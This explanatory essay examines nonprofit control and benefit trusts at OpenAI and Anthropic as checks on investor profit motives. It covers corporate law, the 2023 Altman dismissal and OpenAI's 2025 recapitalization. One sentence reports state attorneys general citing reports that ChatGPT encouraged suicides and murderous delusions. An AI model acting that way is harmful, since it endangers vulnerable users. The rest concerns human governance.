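# Nonprofit control and benefit trusts as remedies for AI developers' profit conflicts

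## What problem are nonprofit control and benefit trusts meant to solve?

Nonprofit control and benefit trusts both let a body with a public mission, rather than investors, choose a company's directors. Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints and removes the directors of a for-profit company. A benefit trust has a public purpose and holds special shares that carry the right to elect directors. Two leading AI developers use these arrangements. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a Long-Term Benefit Trust of up to five trustees elects a majority of the board. The founders of both companies expected AI to affect people far beyond their customers, and they did not want investors' interests alone to determine how it is built and used.

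### A dangerous model worth billions

Suppose a company has trained a model that is ahead of its rivals'. Its own testers estimate a one in a hundred chance that releasing it leads to a catastrophe, say by helping someone make a biological weapon. Better safeguards would take six months. Releasing now would earn $20 billion more than waiting, and the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage. These figures are all invented. Suppose also that the company is worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

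Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Their expected loss from release is therefore 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, and release leaves them $5 billion ahead. For everyone combined, the expected loss is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, and release leaves the world $30 billion behind. The difference falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call such a cost an externality. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for the trust, since the general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain over what a company does to it. Insurance premiums might in principle shift the cost back onto the company. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

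With these numbers, the interests of shareholders and the public conflict only when the chance of catastrophe is between 0.4% and about 1.3%. If the testers had said 2%, shareholders would expect to lose $30 billion by releasing and would also want to wait. Anthropic similarly says it sees no conflict between public benefit and returns in most daily decisions, and that it built the trust with extreme events in mind. But nobody can measure such a probability to within a percentage point, and everyone with money in the company has a reason to believe the lower estimate.

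In November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total, in the offering that Anthropic (2026) announced. The company had reported quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure of a year before. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price erases $150 billion in market value. A delay also does more than postpone profits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts $750 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Some require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements.

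Employees have the same incentive because of how they are paid. AI companies commonly pay them partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in instalments as long as the employee stays. If a delay lowers the share price, their pay is worth less, and they may be able to move to a rival that did not delay.

The effect is larger for executives. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). At the offering price, each stake is worth $19 billion to $20 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a salary of $1.4 million, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him, on paper, more than a thousand years' salary. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The pledge is not legally binding, and it only partly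 weakens the incentive to raise the share price, since someone who plans to fund good causes with shares also wants them to be worth more.

### Boards, duties and shares

A company's board has authority over whether a model is released. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, part of the law that governs both companies, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. In practice, it approves long-term plans and hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Stockholders elect the directors, can vote them out, and are normally the only ones who can sue them.

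A fiduciary duty legally requires someone who manages other people's property or affairs to put those people's interests before their own. Directors owe a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to use their position for private gain, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce both duties with restraint. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflicting interest, even if it turns out badly. *The Delaware Way* (State of Delaware) describes this rule as the centrepiece of the state's corporate law.

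So an ordinary board that held back the dangerous model could probably defend itself in court by arguing that a catastrophe would ruin the company, but not by arguing that it was accepting a loss for the sake of strangers. According to Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026), directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially. The law constrains directors most when a company is for sale. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer from Elon Musk, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Outside a sale, a stockholder vote probably matters more than a lawsuit, because directors who forgo $20 billion against the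 stockholders' wishes can expect to lose their seats.

The remedy at both AI companies acts on that vote through share classes. An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on profits, but a company's charter, its founding document, can separate them, so a body can hold power over a board without any stake in the profits. In Anthropic's amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no general vote. The trust's Class T share elects a majority of directors and has no economic value. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and also pays nothing.

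### Charities, purpose trusts and public benefit corporations

A charity is one candidate to hold that power because it has no owners. Nobody may take its surplus as profit, its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if they do not.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware allows such trusts even when the goal is not charitable, and under Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a person named in the trust's terms may enforce them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They do not include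 members of the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, among those enforcers.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI Group, the company that the OpenAI Foundation controls. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors may discount a PBC's stock because of this duty to balance interests.

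Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' interests against the public's, but in effect the law only permits them to favour the public. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the public benefit gives directors no duty to any member of the public. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, a director wins by showing that the decision was informed, disinterested and one that someone of sound judgment could approve.

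The first Delaware ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026. Stockholders had sued over a financing that could raise two investors' stake in a PBC from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that the directors had to balance the three interests rather than seek the best price, as directors of a conventional company must when selling control. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that PBC boards have significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at the law firm that helped design Anthropic's trust, but their reading fits the statute. A PBC board could hold back the dangerous model for the public's sake, or release it after deliberation, and be equally safe in court. The decision depends on who the directors are and who can replace them, which is the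 problem nonprofit control and benefit trusts are meant to solve.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: a timeline

- 2015: OpenAI begins as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a for-profit business under the nonprofit and caps investors' returns.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, whose early investment documents provide for a forerunner of the trust.
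- 19 September 2023: Anthropic announces the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within five days.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalization, an exchange of capped profit rights for ordinary shares; its chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, values the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion.
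- 1 June 2026: Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing.
- 8 June 2026: OpenAI announces a confidential filing of its own, at a valuation of $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus.
- 20 November 2026: Anthropic closes its public offering.

### Five conditions for an override

A body overrides investors when it makes a company act against their financial interests and the decision stands. To hold back a dangerous model, it needs formal power over the decision, timely information, independence from those who profit, the ability to bear the consequences, and protection against being dissolved or having its rules rewritten. It needs all five, because strength in one does not make up for the lack of another.

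Formal power is the least obvious of these because its limits are easy to miss: the right to choose directors gives trustees only indirect power over the company. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine what directors or managers do from day to day; trustees who disagree must make the effort to remove directors, and may not be able to remove a majority. Persuasion may work sooner, since directors know who can replace them. If it fails, trustees who object on Monday to a release planned for Friday have to replace enough directors, wait for the new board to meet, and hope that the executives obey it.

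The trustees also need to know about the testers' estimate. News that arrives after release is much less useful, because a company can withdraw a model from sale but cannot undo what people have already done with it. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidences. This right helps only if the trustees already suspect that there is something to ask about. If the estimate never leaves the company, they cannot use their votes to act on it, however many they have.

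Overseers are not independent if they would lose money by saying no to the company. Anthropic's trustees hold no Anthropic equity. The OpenAI Foundation's position is more awkward because its stake in the company funds its charitable work. Taylor presents it as an advantage that the stake grows as the company succeeds, but this also means that holding back a model would shrink the budget for curing diseases. Even a trustee with no shares can still take the company's word that 1% is really 0.1%. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "echo chambers" may not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

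A body can pass all these tests and give the order, but still have to reverse it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. If staff resign, customers leave or suppliers call in their debts, the body must soon choose between reversing its decision and losing the company. If the company collapses, its researchers will build the same model elsewhere, so the order will have restrained nobody. Reserves help a company withstand this pressure. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would cover ordinary spending during a long pause, but it is about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz counts in computing commitments.

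Last, people whom the oversight body overrules must not be able to abolish it. Anthropic deliberately lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It defends this on the ground that the trust is an experiment and that designs like it seldom come out right the first time. That is a fair argument, since trustees whom nobody could correct would also be dangerous. But these stockholders include many who would lose money by waiting six months. They may never need to hold the vote, because trustees who know that stockholders could change their powers have a reason to save their objections for something worse than a 1% risk.

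## Why did OpenAI's board fail to keep Sam Altman out in 2023?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive without any investor's approval, and they used it to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. By the night of 21 November, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The directors lost mainly because most of the staff threatened to resign together and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was ready to hire them. The directors had not prepared for either development. The staff's reasons for wanting Altman back are harder to establish, and the people involved still disagree about what the dispute was over.

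### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 without investors. Its original goal was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Kahn, 2019). Less than four years later, its leaders decided that they needed investors. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and knew of no legal structure that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first (OpenAI, 2019).

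Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, defended the company's need for money in 2026, at the trial of fellow co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over its turn to profit. When the judge asked whether the technology could have become powerful without large amounts of capital, Sutskever compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

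OpenAI's solution was a partnership, OpenAI LP, which employed around 100 people, most of the organisation's staff. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control. Each limited partner's return was capped, and any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

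Suppose one of those investors contributed $10 million. It could receive at most $1 billion, so if its share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap therefore didn't change the investor's incentives until its money had grown a hundredfold. Before then, a delayed product would cost it as much as it would cost an ordinary shareholder.

In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in court documents, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic. She also expected Microsoft to make most of its money from cloud computing, which the cap did not cover.

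The other safeguards concerned control. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI LP's duty to its Charter, a statement of its principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These limits addressed the directors' financial interests but not those of employees, who also now stood to gain from a higher valuation.

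### Microsoft's money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It also got an effective veto over certain "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

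Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on its members. As Confino (2023) explained during the crisis, the directors did not answer to shareholders, and Microsoft could not tell them what to do. Nobody consulted Microsoft before Altman's dismissal.

Microsoft still had influence because OpenAI kept needing more money. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, wrote in her notes in 2022 that the goal people at the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her that reaching it was important to keep Microsoft investing. Microsoft committed another $10 billion in January 2023. By November, it had delivered only a fraction of that, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2023). OpenAI was by then reportedly taking in about $80 million a month, but it had lost $540 million in 2022 and might not have lasted long without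 Microsoft's cash.

### The case against Altman

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The three outsiders were half the board, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman.

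Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Departures from the board produced that majority. In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner recalled that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns. At the request of the three outside directors, he then wrote a 52-page memo. He opened it by charging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors, through a disappearing link, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

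### 16 to 21 November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive from the next day. Altman learned of his dismissal at noon on Friday, and the announcement went online immediately. The board wrote, in the text reproduced by SVC Online, that it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that he was "not consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work, but it gave no example. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. By that night, Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned from the company.

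Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ Altman and were ready to file them on Monday. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign.

That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever told the court that he was "not excited" about the idea, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He recalled that the other directors were more favourable, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The proposal was in keeping with OpenAI's 2019 declaration that it would merge with an organisation that shared its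 values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety harder to prioritise.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Murati, the board's interim chief executive, had moved to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new board, so negotiations were already under way. There was still no agreement that night, when Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

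In the staff letter of Monday 20 November, the signatories called on the board to resign and to reinstate Altman and Brockman, and threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft if it refused. More than 750 people signed, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They included Murati and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Sutskever also wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

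On Tuesday, Altman worked out the terms of his return while exchanging texts with Microsoft's executives. He would become chief executive again, stay off the board for the time being, and face an internal investigation. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who kept a seat. OpenAI announced the deal that night.

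### Candour or safety

Shear wrote on Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2023). The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

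The former directors agree with much of this. Toner testified that Altman's removal stemmed from a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than from a single cause. McCauley gave similar reasons and added that senior leaders had been bringing their own concerns to the board. She said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to a courtroom report in The Mendocino Voice (2026).

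Some of what the directors say Altman failed to tell them bears directly on safety, though. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Altman described it as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. This seems to be the most serious safety charge in the case, but the directors had weaker evidence for it than her testimony suggests. Sutskever included the episode in his memo on Murati's word alone, and later admitted that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board.

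David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if Altman had released a model without the required review and misled colleagues about it, a nonprofit's board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000 as an expert, but his point is hard to dispute, because directors who cannot believe the chief executive's reports have no dependable way to learn that a model is dangerous. The quarrel was therefore about candour, which mattered to this board partly because the board was supposed to oversee safety.

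Microsoft's executives suspected that personal friction contributed to Altman's firing. Scott wrote to colleagues on the Sunday that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over a variety of issues (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026), and Nadella told the jury that there may have been "jealousies". Friction may well help explain why Sutskever acted when he did, but it does not explain why three board members who did not work at OpenAI voted with him, or why Murati repeated her criticisms under oath years later. She complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

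None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Microsoft was a defendant, Murati now runs a competing company, and Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI. Musk's lawyers also chose many of the exhibits. But people with opposing interests agree that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and nobody has produced evidence that they were trying to stop a particular model.

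### Poor preparation and silence

WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale considered the dismissal within the board's broad discretion but did not think Altman's conduct required it.

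This review warrants caution, partly because OpenAI never published the full report, as OODAloop (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm and oversaw its work, had also joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman had proposed them. But Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, described the process in much the same terms as the review, calling it rushed and blaming the board's inexperience. His memo listed people the directors might want to question, but he had not spoken to them himself and did not know of any director who had. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

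The directors kept their plan secret because they needed all four of their votes, so Altman could have stopped them by persuading one director to change sides. Telling Microsoft or the senior managers would have risked alerting him. But the directors could have taken some precautions without much added risk, such as drafting a public statement with at least one example that outsiders could check, or finding a successor who had agreed to stay through a revolt. Murati had less than a day to prepare, and Shear arrived in the middle of the crisis.

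After the announcement, the directors said almost nothing more about their reasons. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation, and called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city". For more than three months, OpenAI said little publicly about the reasons, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

A fuller statement might have helped the board on Friday, but by Monday it was probably too late, because the evidence had come from Murati and Sutskever, and both had now signed a letter demanding Altman's return. If the directors had published the memo that afternoon, they would have been asking the staff to believe two witnesses who no longer supported the dismissal. Losing those two looks like the most damaging result of the poor preparation. With a chief executive who was willing to stay and a chief scientist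 who would defend the decision, some of the staff would at least have had someone to follow.

### Money, loyalty and fear for the company

OpenAI's employees had an unusually large sum at stake that week because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged that Monday that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimated that key employees had each been about to hold stakes worth $10 million or more.

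Microsoft calculated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That is an average of about $33 million for each of 750 people. Nadella confirmed the figure only later, and it is unclear how much of the plan the staff knew when they signed. But if they expected anything like it, they had little to fear from leaving. Altman's return would rescue the share sale and a move to Microsoft promised some compensation, so staying at OpenAI under the old board was the worst choice financially.

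This suggests that money mattered, but it does not show that money was the main motive, since loyalty could also explain why employees sided with Altman. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers quit on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and employees were already promising to follow them that weekend. Altman and Brockman may have encouraged some of this loyalty. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of the two men phoning employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup", though her account is second-hand and she was on the losing side. Employees were also signing a letter that their colleagues could read, and once it had hundreds of names, including those of senior executives, a missing name would have been conspicuous.

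Sutskever's change of mind suggests a motive other than money. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend, and he had put it at risk by voting to dismiss Altman. He described a meeting at which the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. By his account, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he thought it was definitely not true in November 2023.

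Other employees may have reasoned similarly. Someone who had joined OpenAI to make AI safe, and had heard no specific charge against Altman, could sincerely believe the directors were wrecking the organisation best placed to do it. The letter doesn't show how many of the 750 signed for this reason, for the money, or out of attachment to Altman. The directors needed an answer for all three groups, and a documented case against Altman might have persuaded only some of them.

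### Microsoft as an alternative employer

Microsoft's main contribution to Altman's return was to make the staff's threat to resign believable. Hundreds of people who say they will resign may hesitate if they have to find new jobs one by one. With Microsoft, they could move as a group to a company that could pay them and already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had no legal power to reinstate Altman, and the court documents made public so far show no sign that it threatened to cut off OpenAI's money or computing power. In public, both Nadella and Shear insisted that the partnership was solid.

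Nadella told the court that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's AI firm. He had earlier testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to go to competitors. If he was right that rivals wanted them, OpenAI's employees might have found other jobs without Microsoft, but probably no other company could have made room for the whole team in a weekend.

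Microsoft also had a say in who would replace the directors. Its executives discussed more than a dozen candidates with Altman in the texts of 21 November, which GeekWire later reported with most of the names restored. Nadella admitted at trial that he had objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. When asked why he had proposed nobody with a background in safety, he said he did not think safety was the problem.

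Microsoft had a lot of influence for an investor without a vote, but that influence had limits. Altman had asked for its executives' opinions, and Nadella noted that the board could have ignored them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky a choice, but Summers joined the board anyway. The title of Meyer (2023), *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, is a fair summary. Microsoft kept its partner intact without having to absorb a $25 billion workforce, and three of the four directors who had surprised it left.

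The job offer also weakened the directors' case for letting OpenAI fail. In theory, a nonprofit that puts its mission first can let its company fail, which is consistent with Toner's reported answer to the executives and with the signed agreements under which investors could lose everything. But OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers, who would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft. Nadella told the jury that if OpenAI had collapsed, the technology "just doesn't disappear". Mostly the same people would have kept building similar models for a conventional corporation whose directors answer to shareholders. For a board that wanted AI to serve humanity rather than investors, this was arguably worse than taking Altman back.

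### A test of dismissal, not of restraint

The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, and no court or investor overturned their vote. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Toner that the directors had violated their duties by firing Altman. But their duty was to humanity, not shareholders, and WilmerHale later agreed that they had been free to dismiss him. The directors gave way because they could not keep the company running after firing him, and a stronger legal right to appoint and remove people would not have solved that problem.

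The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a nonprofit board could hold back a dangerous model. These directors never tried to, and if Shear understood them correctly, they wanted OpenAI to keep selling its products under a different chief executive. A board that delayed a release by six months would not be removing a popular leader, and it could show staff a test result instead of asking them to trust its judgement of a man's character. Some employees would probably support the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she had worried afterwards that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. But a delay might also endanger a share sale, and the board would need the cooperation of executives who might oppose it. One failed dismissal, at a time when employees expected an enormous payout and a rich partner was ready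 to hire them all, cannot show whether these obstacles would outweigh the board's advantages.

The new board fixed some of the weaknesses the crisis had exposed. In March 2024 it announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and a committee on OpenAI's mission. A director in Toner's position might now hear about a skipped safety review without depending on the chief executive. But none of these changes would help the board keep the company going through a mass resignation. Altman regained his board seat the day the changes were announced. Microsoft already had a non-voting observer who, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting observer position on OpenAI board* (2023), could attend meetings and see confidential information.

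## What did the state attorneys general change in OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California preserved the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have ended, and obtained commitments on safety and governance. But they let OpenAI abolish the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit therefore gave up its claim to most of the gains if OpenAI became enormously successful, and received about a quarter of the shares in return. Critics consider that far too little. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit went to trial in 2026 and failed because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

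### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who give away its property, so state attorneys general do this. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

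The nonprofit had a large financial interest to protect, which OpenAI's lawyers described in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In 2019 the nonprofit had received a capped stake in the for-profit business in return for the assets it contributed. It also had the right to all profits above the caps.

Control of the business was valuable too. Buyers usually pay more per share for a whole company than for a few of its shares, because whoever owns the whole company decides what it does. A charity that gives up control without payment therefore loses an asset, even if it keeps its entire financial interest.

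Both attorneys general could sue to stop a restructuring that misused these assets. OpenAI wanted them to promise not to sue, which let them set conditions.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

In September 2024, news broke that Sam Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. In December OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The company's success would pay for the nonprofit's charitable work.

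OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined because the company could not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a restructuring soon.

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham by a competitor, and its lawyers cited a press report that Musk would drop it if the company gave up its for-profit plan. Even an insincere bid was a problem for OpenAI because it gave the public a price to compare with what the nonprofit would receive.

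Opposition also came from people with no competing business. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charitable assets properly valued, and hand them to charities independent of OpenAI. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise the Not for Private Gain open letters, which urged both attorneys general to stop the plan. Other former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, calling nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" that had helped OpenAI recruit. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted this brief to Bonta as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission.

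OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025. The nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation, and it alone would appoint the directors and could remove them at any time. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, while OpenAI credited its own deliberation and its talks with civic leaders and the two offices. The letters and the lawsuit probably helped, but the attorneys general were the more immediate threat. In March, a federal judge had already refused Musk's request to block the conversion, although she offered him an early trial (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*).

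Settling the terms took the next five months. In September, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. That month the attorneys general sent OpenAI's board an angry letter about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. They told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that obligation. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

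Critics doubted that the nonprofit had gained much from the reversal. Obsolete argued that the final plan mostly gave OpenAI what it had wanted from the start, and noted that the two boards were identical except for one director. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. These are good reasons to doubt that the directors will use their power, but the December plan would have denied that power to them and to any more independent directors who might replace them.

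### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares at a set price. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will get these shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and will get more of them the further the price is above that level. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation could receive.

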